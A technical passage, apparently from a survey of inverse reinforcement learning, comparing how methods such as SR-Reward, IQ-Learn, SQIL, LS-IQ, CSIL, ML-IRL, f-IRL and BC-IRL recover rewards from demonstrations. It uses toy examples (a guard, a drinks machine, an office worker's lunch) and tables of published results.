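*SR-Reward* (Azad, Padar and colleagues, 2025) learns the expert's successor features instead of the learner's. The reward for a state and action is the length of the successor feature vector, ‖ψ_E(s,a)‖. It doesn't depend on the learner's policy, so it doesn't vanish when the learner matches the expert. Azad and colleagues pretrain the reward network for 10,000 steps and then keep updating it alongside the learner, so the reward still changes during training, but not in response to the learner. The method also works offline, without interacting with the environment.

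This length is meant to indicate how often the expert visits a state-action pair. Azad and colleagues base this on earlier work that used the length as a visit count for exploration, and they acknowledge that they have no theory for using it as a reward. It may not track visits, because their state features are non-negative and add up to 1. In a task that never ends, the state part of an exact ψ_E therefore always adds up to 1/(1 − γ), however common or rare the pair is. The length then measures how concentrated the expert's future is on a few features.

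With only the two post features, the guard would receive 7.34 for staying at the gate and between 7.09 and 7.11 for each other move. A policy that maximised this reward would never leave the gate, but the expert spends 40% of its discounted time in the lobby, so the expert isn't optimal for this reward.

A second component discourages the learner from leaving the demonstrations. Azad and colleagues add noise to the expert's states and actions, and train the network to give these altered pairs a lower reward the further they are from the originals. This works only near the demonstrations, and the reward can still be too high far from them, so they recommend the method for offline training only.

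They tested the reward with two offline algorithms and five seeds per task. On a scale where the expert scores about 100, one of the algorithms, SparseQL, had these results:

| | Behavioural cloning | SparseQL, true reward | SparseQL, SR-Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 105 | 106 | 106 |
| Walker | 71 | 84 | 74 |
| Hand: hammering a nail | 114 | 71 | 117 |
| Hand: opening a door | 77 | 78 | 104 |
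| Gripper: stacking cubes | 51 | – | 71 |
| Gripper: turning a tap | 20 | – | 52 |

SR-Reward is clearly useful for the last three tasks. But a score above that of the true reward shows only that SR-Reward is easier to learn from, not that it is more accurate. Offline algorithms tend to stay close to their data, so when all the data come from an expert, even an uninformative reward may produce good behaviour. Azad and colleagues also selected each run's best checkpoint by its return in the environment, which someone without the true reward could not do.

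### Preferences from several demonstrators

*PsiPhi-Learning* (Filos, Lyle et al., 2021) uses demonstrations to infer what different agents want in a shared environment, such as drivers with different destinations on the same roads. All the agents share one set of features φ(s,a), but each agent k has its own successor features ψ_k and preference weights w_k.

Ordinary temporal-difference learning starts from φ and finds ψ. Their inverse temporal-difference learning goes in the other direction:

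1. Fit ψ_k and w_k so that the exponential of ψ_k(s,a)·w_k, normalised over the actions, predicts agent k's choices.
2. Fit φ so that φ(s,a) equals ψ_k(s,a) − γψ_k(s′,a′) on the recorded steps of every agent, adjusting ψ_k as well.

Agent k's reward is then φ(s,a)·w_k. Unlike SFM's witness, this reward is a permanent estimate of the agent's preferences, and learning it requires no interaction with the environment.

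However, the first step determines only the differences between actions in the same state. Filos and colleagues prove that the method recovers features up to potential shaping. With a single demonstrator, one perfect fit assigns the guard a reward of 0.03 for choosing the gate and −0.19 for choosing the lobby. These rewards are tied to the choices rather than the posts, so they would mislead a new guard whose choices led to different posts.

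The recursion also has no entropy term, although Filos and colleagues describe the agents as soft-optimal. If an agent is soft-optimal in the usual sense, its recovered reward includes an extra term, γ times the expected entropy of its policy at the next state. This term makes no difference for the guard, who is equally unpredictable at both posts, but in other cases it rewards the learner for reaching states where the agent acted randomly.

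They tested the recovered reward by training new policies on it in the environments where they had recorded the demonstrations. These policies scored 92% of what the same algorithm achieved with the true reward at a traffic roundabout, 77% in a grid with coloured coins and 35% in FruitBot, a video game. GAIL scored 77%, 73% and 31%. With three runs per method, only the roundabout result is a clear improvement over GAIL. In the coin grid, three of the learned features corresponded to red, green and yellow coins, so the weights were easy to read as preferences.

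### Imitation with a pretrained model

SFM trains from scratch for every expert. A behaviour foundation model instead learns many policies in one environment before it is given any demonstrations, then imitates an expert by choosing among those policies. *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models* (Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2024) uses a forward-backward model, which trains on exploration data without rewards. The model's backward network maps a state to a feature vector B(s). Its forward network predicts successor features for a family of policies π_z, each labelled by a vector z.

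The label z for a reward r is the average of r(s)B(s) over the exploration data. If the model were perfect, π_z would be optimal for r. In practice it is approximately optimal at best.

One way to imitate is to search for the z whose policy matches the expert's features. Pirotta and colleagues compare the discounted features that follow each state of the demonstration, whereas SFM compares only the totals from the start. The comparison at each state is stricter and can distinguish policies that behave differently but have the same average totals. For example, if there are two states and both are equally likely starting points, a policy that always switches between them and one that always stays visit each state equally often on average. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey, also warns that matching state occupancies doesn't guarantee similar behaviour.

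A much simpler method sets z to the average of B(s) over the expert's states. The implied reward in each state is the expert's frequency there divided by that state's frequency in the exploration data. This reward lasts, but it isn't the expert's own reward. For example, if exploration had covered both posts equally, a long demonstration would give the guard a reward of about 1.11 at the gate and 0.89 in the lobby, and the best policy would again be to stay at the gate.

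Pirotta and colleagues tested these methods on 21 tasks with one demonstration each. The scores are percentages of the expert's return.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Pretrained model, pursuing the state 10 steps ahead in the demonstration | 77 |
| New offline training on an inferred reward (TD3-IL) | 70 |
| Pretrained model, average of the expert's B(s) | 69 |
| Pretrained model, behavioural cloning over z | 68 |
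| Pretrained model, feature matching | 51 |
| New behavioural cloning | 31 |

Averaging B(s) took under five seconds, compared with about seven hours for TD3-IL. Feature matching was the weakest of the methods that used the pretrained model. This doesn't contradict SFM's results, since here the method could only choose among existing policies, without further training. The best method retraces a single demonstration, so it doesn't produce a policy that could continue after the demonstration ends.

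The time saved does not include pretraining, which has to be repeated for each environment and took about 14 hours on one graphics card in *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026). The pretrained model also limits the quality of imitation, and Pirotta and colleagues note that even unlimited demonstrations may not lead to the best policy. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) addresses this by adapting the policies after pretraining. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), forward-backward models overestimated values more when the exploration data were scarcer or worse.

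The linear relation between rewards and z also limits all standard successor-feature methods. A short vector can't represent every detail of a reward, so a reward for one exact spot spreads to its surroundings. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) calls this "reward blurring" and replaces the linear relation by determining z in stages, with later features depending on the parts already chosen. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues have extended behaviour foundation models to a simulated humanoid, which can follow a recorded motion, reach a goal or maximise a given reward.

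## Recovering the reward through a value function

The witness in Successor Feature Matching vanishes once the learner matches the expert, which leaves no reward to reuse. A soft Q-function, by contrast, determines both a policy and a reward, so a method that fits Q to the demonstrations obtains both without a discriminator.

### The inverse soft Bellman operator

The soft equations usually lead from a reward to Q, but they also work in reverse. For any table of numbers Q(s,a), compute V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a). The reward for which Q is the soft Q-function is then

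r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[ V(s′) | s,a ].

This map from Q to r is the inverse soft Bellman operator. In the lunch example, turning left after a café lunch has a Q-value of 4.68 and leads to the café, whose soft value is 4.97. The reward is therefore 4.68 − ½ × 4.97 ≈ 2.20, the worker's true reward for a café lunch.

The map is one-to-one because the soft equations have exactly one solution for each reward. Cao and colleagues' formula for the rewards that fit a policy is the same operator, with Q split into log π and v. Demonstrations therefore determine the differences between a state's Q-values but not their level, V(s).

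### From a game to a single maximisation

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, used the operator to remove the game between policy and reward. In their main version, the reward maximises and the policy minimises

E_expert[ Σ γ^t (r − c r²) ] − E_π[ Σ γ^t r ] − H(π),

where H is the learner's discounted entropy and c > 0 sets the weight of a penalty on squared rewards. For a fixed r, finding the best policy is a complete reinforcement learning problem.

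For a fixed Q it is much easier. Let V^π(s) be the average of Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) over the learner's actions, and let the reward be Q(s,a) − γE[V^π(s′)]. The learner's total reward plus entropy then telescopes to V^π(s₀). The policy now enters the objective only through V^π, which lowers the expert's reward and also appears with a minus sign at the start. The minimising policy is therefore the one with the highest V^π in every state. As the first section showed, that policy is π_Q(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), so only a maximisation over Q remains:

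J(Q) = E_expert[ Σ γ^t (r_Q − c r_Q²) ] − V(s₀).

Here r_Q is the reward that the operator assigns to Q. The argument requires r − c r² to increase with r, which it does only up to r = 1/(2c). Garg and colleagues show that the solution lies in this range, and that J is concave in Q when r − c r² is increasing. If Q is a neural network, J is still not concave in the network's weights.

When actions are continuous, the sum over actions in V is intractable, so IQ-Learn trains a second network to approximate π_Q, using the policy update from soft actor-critic. Training again alternates between two networks, but the policy is fitted to Q rather than trained against it.

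### Behavioural cloning without the penalty

If c is zero, J(Q) is the maximum-entropy log-likelihood from the first section, with r_Q as the reward. Writing r_Q as Q(s_t,a_t) − γV(s_{t+1}) makes the value terms telescope, which leaves

E_expert[ Σ γ^t ( Q(s_t,a_t) − V(s_t) ) ] = E_expert[ Σ γ^t log π_Q(a_t|s_t) ].

With Q unrestricted, maximising this objective is behavioural cloning. The objective no longer depends on the transition law. Adding the same number to all the Q-values in one state doesn't change it, and the Q-values in states the expert never visits don't affect it.

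At the drinks machine, the expert chooses tea with probability 0.8 and coffee with probability 0.2, so the likelihood is highest when Q is log 4 ≈ 1.39 higher for tea than for coffee. Any Q-values with this difference fit the expert equally well, so the demonstrations don't determine V. With γ = 0.9, setting V to 0 gives rewards of −0.22 for tea and −1.61 for coffee, while setting V to 16.1 gives the true rewards of 1.39 and 0.

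### What the penalty and online data add

The penalty removes this freedom. Adding a constant to every reward changes the expert's total reward and V(s₀) by the same amount, so only the penalty responds, and it is smallest when the expert's average reward is zero. The solutions for the drinks machine are:

| Penalty weight c | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Gap in Q | Learner's probability of tea |
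|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | free | free | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 0.27 | −1.09 | 1.36 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | −0.93 | 1.17 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | −0.60 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

A strong penalty shrinks the gap and makes the learner more random than the expert. For a given learner, the best reward is (1 − ρ_π/ρ_E)/(2c), where ρ_π and ρ_E are the occupancies of the learner and the expert. If the learner matched the expert, this reward would be zero everywhere. The recovered preference for tea therefore comes from a small remaining mismatch divided by a small c. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the solution may differ slightly from the expert. In most of their experiments, they gave the entropy bonus a weight of about 0.01 or less, and a weight of 0.01 has the same effect on the policy as making c 100 times smaller.

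The penalty also makes the objective depend on the transition law again, because r_Q includes the value of the next state. This links the Q-values of neighbouring states, which cloning treats separately.

The telescoping behind Successor Feature Matching's replay estimate also works for V(s₀), so the last term of J can be estimated from either the expert's data or the learner's. With the expert's data, the method works offline and amounts to cloning plus the penalty. The learner's data would give the same exact value of J, but in practice IQ-Learn draws these steps from a replay buffer without weighting them by γ^t. This in effect treats every visited state as a possible starting state and pushes its value down. On the simulated robots, Garg and colleagues also applied the penalty to the learner's own steps. A state the expert never visited then gets Q-values that depend on where its actions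 lead.

Garg and colleagues illustrated the benefit with a 100-step task with three states. The first action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and the single demonstration never visited one of them. Behavioural cloning learned nothing about that state and scored 54 on average. Online IQ-Learn learned which action leads back to the demonstrated state and scored the maximum of 100.

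It also did well on simulated robots when given one demonstration for each. The table includes ValueDICE, an earlier method that also learns a Q-function but updates its policy adversarially.

| | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Walker | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 3253 | 3080 | 4014 | 2299 | 233 |
| ValueDICE | 3312 | 3836 | 3843 | 1806 | 645 |
| IQ-Learn | 3546 | 5077 | 5134 | 4363 | 5227 |
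| Expert | 3533 | 5098 | 5275 | 4700 | 5313 |

Later comparisons have been less favourable to IQ-Learn. In one by Jain and colleagues, it came last. Its performance seems to depend heavily on the tasks and the tuning. A later section covers work that applies it to text.

Garg and colleagues also measured the correlation between the recovered and true rewards, which was 0.99 on Hopper, 0.86 on Half-Cheetah and 0.67 on the video game Pong. The Hopper figure compares totals for whole episodes, and GAIL's reward reached 0.90 on the same measure. Any reward that is positive at every step gives a higher total the longer Hopper stays upright, so a high correlation there is weak evidence of reward recovery. In their 2026 paper on loop-free inverse reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues compared rewards for individual state-action pairs on six other tasks. IQ-Learn's correlation averaged 0.53,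 against 0.66 for AIRL. Potential shaping can lower this correlation without changing the optimal policy, so it is also an imperfect test of reward recovery.

### Why the reward remains tied to its environment

Suppose IQ-Learn has unlimited data from the office worker and a very weak penalty. It then finds the expert's policy exactly and, among the rewards that fit it, selects the one with the smallest average square on the expert's data:

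| Today's lunch | Turn | True reward | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| canteen | left | 0 | 0.09 |
| canteen | right | 0 | −0.82 |
| café | left | 2.20 | 0.46 |
| café | right | 2.20 | −0.46 |

The true reward depends only on the lunch place, but the recovered one is higher for left turns from both. The selected levels V(s) differ from the worker's true soft values, which leaves a shaping term in the recovered reward that depends on where each turn led in the source environment. If the café and the canteen swap premises, a policy trained on the recovered reward turns left, to the canteen, 68% of the time, while the worker would turn right, to the café, 75% of the time.

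IQ-Learn can also compute a reward for each observed transition, r(s,a,s′) = Q(s,a) − γV(s′), and one might hope to use it with the new environment's transitions. This does no better than copying the policy. Under any transition law, the soft equations for this reward read

Q_new(s,a) = Q(s,a) + γE[ V_new(s′) − V(s′) ],

and their solution is Q_new = Q. Training on this reward to the optimum, with the same entropy weight, therefore returns π_Q in every environment. After the swap, the learner would still turn left three days in four.

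AIRL's argument for disentangled rewards requires the recovered reward to depend only on the state, so it doesn't cover either version. Garg and colleagues list the dependence on the environment's dynamics as a limitation of their method.

They also offer a variant meant to recover a state-only reward. It replaces the expert's actions in J with the learner's actions at the expert's states, so it doesn't need the expert's actions. For a given learner, the best reward is then (1 − d_π(s)/d_E(s))/(2c), where d_π and d_E are the state occupancies of the learner and the expert. This reward is the same for every action. In a point maze, it was high on all sides of the goal, as a state-only reward should be. But the formula still measures how the learner's visits differ from the expert's, not what the expert prefers. On Hopper, the variant scored 2507 with one demonstration and 3465 with ten.

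### Fixed rewards of 1 and 0

The expert's term in J, r − c r², equals −c(r − 1/(2c))² plus a constant, so maximising it pulls the reward on the expert's data towards the fixed value 1/(2c). Soft Q imitation learning (SQIL; Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) had already used fixed rewards. It fills a replay buffer with demonstrations given a reward of 1, adds the learner's own steps with a reward of 0, and runs ordinary soft Q-learning on equal amounts of each.

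Reddy and colleagues derive SQIL from behavioural cloning with a squared penalty on the implied reward, applied to both the demonstrations and the agent's own experience. When γ = 1, the gradient of this regularised objective is proportional to SQIL's gradient plus the gradient of V(s₀), a term that SQIL omits. IQ-Learn later used essentially the same regularised objective on the simulated robots.

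SQIL is not designed to recover the expert's reward. At the drinks machine, an action's average reward in the balanced data is π_E/(π_E + π), which is also the output of GAIL's best discriminator. This average approaches 1/2 for both drinks as the learner approaches the expert. The learner's tea probability settles at 0.57 with an entropy weight of 1 and at 0.79 with a weight of 0.01. Reddy and colleagues note this change in the reward and recommend stopping training when the error in the soft equations is smallest. They did not prove that SQIL matches the expert's occupancy, even with unlimited demonstrations.

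It still worked well as an imitation method. In a car-racing game, they started the learner at right angles to the track, a position that never occurs in the demonstrations. SQIL scored 375, behavioural cloning −45 and GAIL −97, against 480 for the expert. They then removed parts of the method on Lunar Lander, again from an unfamiliar starting position:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| SQIL | 0.89 |
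| SQIL with γ = 0 | 0.41 |
| SQIL without the learner's data | 0.12 |
| Regularised cloning, with the V(s₀) term | 0.66 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.07 |

From the usual starting position, all five succeeded in 84% to 93% of episodes. The learner's data and the link between successive states therefore matter mainly when the learner leaves the demonstrated states.

### Bounded targets in LS-IQ

Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, traced several instabilities in IQ-Learn to its reward. With the penalty on the expert's data only, the best reward is (1 − ρ_π/ρ_E)/(2c), which goes to minus infinity wherever the learner goes and the expert doesn't. Splitting the penalty equally between the two kinds of data changes the best reward to

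r = (1/c) (ρ_E − ρ_π)/(ρ_E + ρ_π),

which always lies between −1/c and 1/c. IQ-Learn's code already split the penalty on continuous tasks, but its theory didn't cover this. Al-Hafez and colleagues show that the objective then amounts to least-squares Q-learning with a reward of 1/c for the expert's steps and −1/c for the learner's. SQIL's 0 becomes a negative number because the V(s₀) term is back.

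The fixed rewards expose an error in IQ-Learn, which gives terminal states a value of zero. A learner whose steps are all pulled towards −1 can gain by falling over, since nothing is subtracted afterwards. LS-IQ instead assumes that the same reward continues forever after the episode ends. With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, a fall is worth −100 instead of −1. In the experiments, the direct form of IQ-Learn did poorly on Hopper, Walker and a simulated Atlas humanoid, where falls can end an episode early, but not on Ant and Half-Cheetah, where episodes almost always run to a fixed length. The form that treats every visited state as a start should be less affected by this error, because it pushes those states' values down harder.

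LS-IQ also replaces the moving target for the expert's Q-values with a constant, the highest value the fixed rewards allow, and clips the learner's targets to the range of possible values. In the ablations, the constant target improved performance significantly. Adding two networks to make the policy update match the theory had little effect. Al-Hafez and colleagues say that the constant target has only an intuitive justification and biases the solution towards the expert's data. The constant target also makes Q less useful for inferring preferences, since the expert's tea and coffee choices at the drinks machine would get the same target.

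With between 1 and 25 demonstrations, LS-IQ matched or beat GAIL, IQ-Learn and SQIL, and it did almost as well when a second model had to predict the expert's actions. These results concern imitation, not the recovered reward. *RIZE* (2025) continues the work on regularisation, starting from the same operator and squared penalty and proposing an adaptive form.

### A reward from the cloned policy

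Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, avoid the joint optimisation by cloning the expert first. Their method, CSIL, then fixes the reward as

r(s,a) = α( log π_BC(a|s) − log p(a|s) ),

where π_BC is the cloned policy, p is a uniform prior over actions and α is a temperature. For the drinks machine with α = 1, this is 0.47 for tea and −0.92 for coffee. If the expert is soft-optimal and the clone is exact, the reward is a shaped version of the true one.

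The form of the policy network determines the reward in states far from the demonstrations. CSIL uses a network whose predictions return to the uniform prior in those states, so the reward there is zero. In states near the demonstrations, the expert's actions earn a positive reward and other actions a negative one. A learner that leaves the demonstrated states therefore gains reward by returning to them and acting as the expert did.

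With temperature α and the uniform prior, however, further training cannot improve on the clone. Reward plus entropy bonus equals −α times the learner's divergence from the clone, so the clone is already optimal whatever the transition probabilities. Improvement requires a different trade-off, which CSIL's fine-tuning makes by penalising departures from the clone with a separate temperature β. With α = β = 1, this makes the drinks machine learner choose tea 94% of the time. The change can help a robot recover from mistakes, but it also makes the learner less random than an expert whose randomness was deliberate.

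Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, found that the parameters in the original CSIL implementation grew uncontrollably during training, which slowed learning. They stabilised training with batch and weight normalisation and used the method to improve pi-0.5, a large pretrained robot policy. The large model stays frozen, and the robot executes the average of the large model's action and a small CSIL policy's action. Training the small policy only to correct the large model gave a poor reward, probably because the small policy then modelled the large model's errors instead of the expert's behaviour.

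On six simulated manipulation tasks, the method maintained or improved pi-0.5's success rate and reached at least 90% on five of them. It outperformed reinforcement learning on sparse task rewards and avoided the usual early collapse, since the initial policy was already optimal for the initial reward. On a real robot, it learned a manipulation task with under 30 minutes of practice. These results are good evidence that a clone's log-probabilities can guide fine-tuning in the source environment, though the reward still depends just as much on the expert's old actions.

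### Q-score matching

Chen and colleagues' loop-free method (2026) also starts from a cloned policy, but then estimates the missing levels. It is for continuous actions and uses a diffusion policy, which generates an action by gradually removing noise. Such a policy learns the score, ∇ₐ log π_E(a|s), which is the direction in which a small change to an action makes it more typical of the expert. For a soft-optimal expert, log π_E = Q − V. Since V doesn't depend on the action, the score is also the gradient of Q with respect to the action.

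The method has three stages, each of which runs once:

1. Fit a Q-network whose action gradients match the score, with a margin that keeps the expert's actions above slightly altered ones. Then fit V to it.
2. Estimate an offset b(s) for each state, add it to Q, and fit V again.
3. Train a reward network on Q(s,a) − γV(s′).

The second stage is necessary because gradients determine only how Q varies between actions, so its level in each state is again undetermined. Chen and colleagues choose b mainly to make the implied squared reward small across recorded transitions. They also set Q to zero in states where an episode has ended. Apart from that constraint, the result is nearly the same as using a very weak IQ-Learn penalty. A preference for small rewards suits tasks in which most steps give no reward, but for the office worker it produced a reward for turning left.

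The offset helps in practice, since removing it lowered performance on all the tasks tested. The table compares the method with three others, with correlations averaged over six tasks. The hours include training the diffusion policy. DIFO is an adversarial method that uses a diffusion model as its discriminator.

| | Correlation with true reward | Rank correlation | Hours, small maze | Hours, kitchen | Hours, hand with pen |
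|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free method | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 1.87 | 1.71 |
| DIFO | 0.68 | 0.76 | 2.47 | 7.40 | 10.83 |
| AIRL | 0.66 | 0.74 | 1.38 | 9.55 | 4.83 |
| IQ-Learn | 0.53 | 0.64 | 6.88 | 13.72 | 14.88 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the speed to never updating the reward and the policy in response to each other. They also trained new policies on the recovered rewards in the maze and kitchen tasks. These policies performed best or nearly best in most settings, but they were tested in the original environments. Performance fell with half or a quarter of the demonstrations, because the first stage learns Q only around the expert's actions. Replacing the diffusion policy with flow matching, another type of generative model, also gave weaker rewards for the same number of training epochs. Errors in the score carry through all three stages, and no later stage corrects them.

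## Recovering an explicit reward by gradient descent

IQ-Learn computes its reward from a Q-function, so any information about the source environment in Q also enters the reward. One can instead represent the reward with a separate parameterized function r_θ, which can depend only on the state if desired, and update θ by gradient steps. The main difficulty is still computing the second average in the likelihood gradient, which requires the soft-optimal policy for the current θ.

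### One policy step for each reward step

Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, write the task as two nested problems. The outer problem is to choose the θ that makes the demonstrations most probable under π_θ. The inner problem is to find π_θ, the soft-optimal policy for r_θ. Older methods solve the inner problem again after every change in θ. Their algorithm, ML-IRL, takes one step on each problem in turn:

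1. Compute the soft Q-function of the current policy under the current reward.
2. Make the new policy proportional to exp Q in every state.
3. Draw one expert trajectory and one trajectory from the new policy.
4. Compute Σ γ^t ∇r_θ along both, and add a small multiple of the difference, expert minus learner, to θ.

The last step is biased because the new policy is not yet soft-optimal for r_θ. The proof shows that the bias stays small. A policy step shrinks the error in Q by at least a factor of γ, while a reward step moves the target a little:

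error_k ≤ γ error_{k−1} + 2L‖θ_k − θ_{k−1}‖.

Here L limits how fast the optimal Q-values change with θ. In the long run, the error can't exceed 2L/(1 − γ) times the largest reward step, so the policy stays close to optimal for the current reward if the reward changes slowly.

Over K iterations with a step size proportional to 1/√K, the average squared length of the likelihood gradient shrinks as 1/√K, so bringing it below ε takes on the order of 1/ε² iterations. In general, the theorem guarantees only a stationary point of the likelihood. If the reward is linear in known features, the likelihood is concave and every stationary point is a global maximum. Even a global maximum need not be the true reward, since any shaped version of the true reward that r_θ can represent fits the expert equally well.

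The proof also assumes exact soft Q-functions, a smooth reward function, and an environment where the influence of the starting state fades under every policy. The checkerboard from the section on identification fails the last condition because its colours alternate forever. In their experiments, Zeng and colleagues replaced the first two steps with ten episodes of soft actor-critic training, starting from the previous networks.

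*Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) extends the single-loop algorithm to very wide neural networks and proves that it approaches a globally optimal reward estimate. The bound on the number of steps needed to reach error ε is of order 1/ε⁸, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 256.

### How the likelihood update differs from an adversarial one

An adversary that picks the reward to maximise the expert's return minus the current learner's would compute the same difference as step 4. The two methods therefore do the same arithmetic for a single small step, but they maximise different functions.

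At the drinks machine, let the reward be x for tea and 0 for coffee. The expert chooses tea with probability 0.8 and the learner with probability 0.5. The adversary's objective is 0.8x − 0.5x = 0.3x, which grows without limit as x increases. An adversary that optimises fully, as in the algorithm Xu and colleagues analyse, therefore sets x to the largest allowed value. The log-likelihood is 0.8x − log(1 + eˣ). It has the same slope of 0.3 at x = 0 but peaks at log 4 ≈ 1.39, the true preference, because it includes the change in the learner's choices as the reward changes.

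| | Return-gap adversary | AIRL | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | expert's return minus learner's | classification error | improbability of the demonstrations |
| Expert compared with | current learner | current learner | soft-optimal policy for r_θ |
| Once the learner matches the expert | all rewards score the same | f = log π_E | r_θ, for which the expert is soft-optimal |

An appendix to *f-IRL* argues that AIRL's gradient equals the likelihood gradient only at the global optimum. This is slightly too strict, because in the drinks machine example, AIRL's gradient was exactly half the likelihood gradient for a learner that chose evenly and had f = log π, well before it reached the optimum.

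The likelihood method also avoids a restriction that hurts AIRL when transitions are random. In the three-state example with the coin, AIRL's discriminator moves away from the true reward even if it starts there, whereas the likelihood gradient is zero at the true reward. This gradient is also zero at the wrong reward (0.5, 0, 0.5), and a run that starts from zero rewards ends there, up to a constant, because the coin sends the agent to states 1 and 3 equally often. If the agent also has a third action, "right", maximum likelihood with one free reward per state recovers the true reward up to a constant.

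### f-IRL: the gradient as a covariance

*f-IRL* compares how often the expert and the learner visit each state, and changes the reward to bring the two distributions closer. The "f" refers to f-divergences, a family of measures of the difference between distributions, and is unrelated to AIRL's f.

The derivation uses the path model from the first section, with an entropy weight of 1. A small change in θ then changes the log-probability of a path by Σ∇r_θ along that path, minus the average of this sum over all paths. The average of any path quantity X therefore changes by the covariance of X with Σ∇r_θ. The number of visits to a state is one such quantity, which gives the gradient of the learner's state distribution ρ_θ. Combining this with the effect of each state's frequency on the divergence gives

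∇(divergence) = (1/T) Cov( Σ c(u(s_t)), Σ ∇r_θ(s_t) ).

T is the number of steps, and u(s) = ρ_E(s)/ρ_θ(s) is the density ratio. The function c is −u for the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(ρ_E‖ρ_θ), 1 − log u for the reverse one and −log(1 + u) for the Jensen–Shannon divergence. All three decrease with u, so descending the gradient raises the reward along paths through states that the learner visits too rarely.

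To estimate the ratio u, f-IRL fits a density model to the learner's states if the expert's density is known. If only samples are available, it trains an ordinary classifier D at each iteration and uses D/(1 − D) as the ratio. This classifier only measures the mismatch between learner and expert. When the learner matches the expert, D becomes 1/2 and the covariance becomes zero, so the reward stops changing but is not erased.

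A user can also write the expert's density by hand, for instance to spread visits evenly over a room. With the reverse divergence, this density need not be normalized, because a constant factor drops out of the covariance. In a test with a uniform target, the recovered reward rose with distance from the starting corner, since the agent needs more reward to reach distant places.

The covariance formula is exact only for deterministic transitions. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent either to a street where it chooses between two shops or to a street with no choice. The reward for the first street can't affect behaviour, so its gradient should be zero. But if the expert chooses between the shops 80 to 20 and the learner 50 to 50, the reverse-divergence formula gives 0.03, and a descent step would wrongly lower the street's reward. The paper's claim that its state-only reward transfers to all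 dynamics relies on AIRL's Theorem 5.1, which also requires deterministic transitions.

Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, state that f-IRL's forward-divergence gradient is proportional to the likelihood gradient when the reward is state-only. A small example contradicts this. A bridge leads to a museum or a park, and a tunnel leads to a station. The learner takes the three routes equally often, while the expert goes to the museum half the time and to the park and the station a quarter of the time each. With a separate reward for each place, the two methods change the rewards in these directions:

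| | Expert's visits | Learner's visits | Likelihood | f-IRL, forward divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 0.75 | 0.67 | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| Museum | 0.50 | 0.33 | +0.17 | +0.10 |
| Park | 0.25 | 0.33 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Tunnel | 0.25 | 0.33 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Station | 0.25 | 0.33 | −0.08 | −0.08 |

f-IRL barely lowers the park's reward because the way there crosses the bridge, which the learner uses too little. The likelihood update treats each place separately. Both updates are zero once the visits match.

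The f-IRL experiments tested whether the final reward was usable by training new policies on it from scratch in the source environment. These policies reached 82% to 102% of the expert's return on four simulated robots, averaged over the three divergences. Plain maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning did about as well, at 79% to 96%, so it isn't clear that matching state distributions gives a better reward.

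### BC-IRL: judging a reward by the policy it trains

Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BC-IRL*, judge a reward by what a learner does after training on it. The learner takes a reinforcement learning step on the current reward r_ψ, which changes its parameters from θ to θ′. The method then measures how far the updated policy's actions are from the expert's, and adjusts the reward to reduce that error:

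∇_ψ loss = (∂loss/∂θ′)(∂θ′/∂ψ).

The second factor measures how θ′ would have differed under a slightly different reward. It can be calculated because the rewards multiply the changes in the action probabilities in a policy-gradient step. At the drinks machine, an extra reward of 1 for tea would raise the learner's probability of choosing tea from 0.50 to 0.56 in one step of size 1 on its log-odds. This is closer to the expert's 0.8, so the method uses the behavioural cloning loss to raise the reward for tea rather than to change the policy directly.

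Training the reward by gradient descent through the policy update requires that update to be differentiable with respect to the reward. Proximal policy optimisation qualifies, but soft actor-critic doesn't, because its policy update uses a learned value function instead of the reward. Szot and colleagues take only one policy step per reward step and continue from the previous policy. They therefore evaluate the reward by how it improves the current policy, not by the policy it would train from scratch.

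That can go wrong when the expert's randomness is deliberate. Once the drinks machine learner chooses tea with probability 0.8, any remaining preference for tea in the reward pushes that probability higher, unless the policy update includes an entropy bonus. Without the bonus, the only fixed point is where the policy matches the expert and the rewards for tea and coffee are equal. With very small steps, the policy and the reward circle that point, much like the two players in the game xy. With an entropy bonus of weight β, they settle where the policy matches the expert and the rewards differ by β log 4, which is the true preference on a different scale.

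The experiments used reaching tasks instead, where the expert heads for a goal. In a point-mass task with four demonstrations, BC-IRL learned a reward shaped like a bowl around the goal, while AIRL's reward was high only along the demonstrated paths. Exact maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning also overfitted to those paths even though it has no adversary, so the adversary was not the cause. The BC-IRL reward has to guide the learner through every state it explores, which may explain its smoother shape.

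### The cost of a reward update

All of these methods train the policy for a while between reward updates, but none solves a full reinforcement learning problem each time. The training amounts below come from the original experiments or, for AIRL, from the f-IRL paper's tests on a robot arm. The times come from the 2025 comparison by Chen and colleagues.

| | Policy training per iteration | Reward or discriminator training | Seconds per iteration |
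|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | 10 episodes | 60 discriminator steps | 5–8 |
| f-IRL | 10 episodes | 2 reward steps, plus a density model or classifier | 16–85 |
| ML-IRL | 10 episodes | 1 reward step from 5 learner trajectories | 93–166 |
| BC-IRL | 1 policy update | 1 reward step through that update | – |

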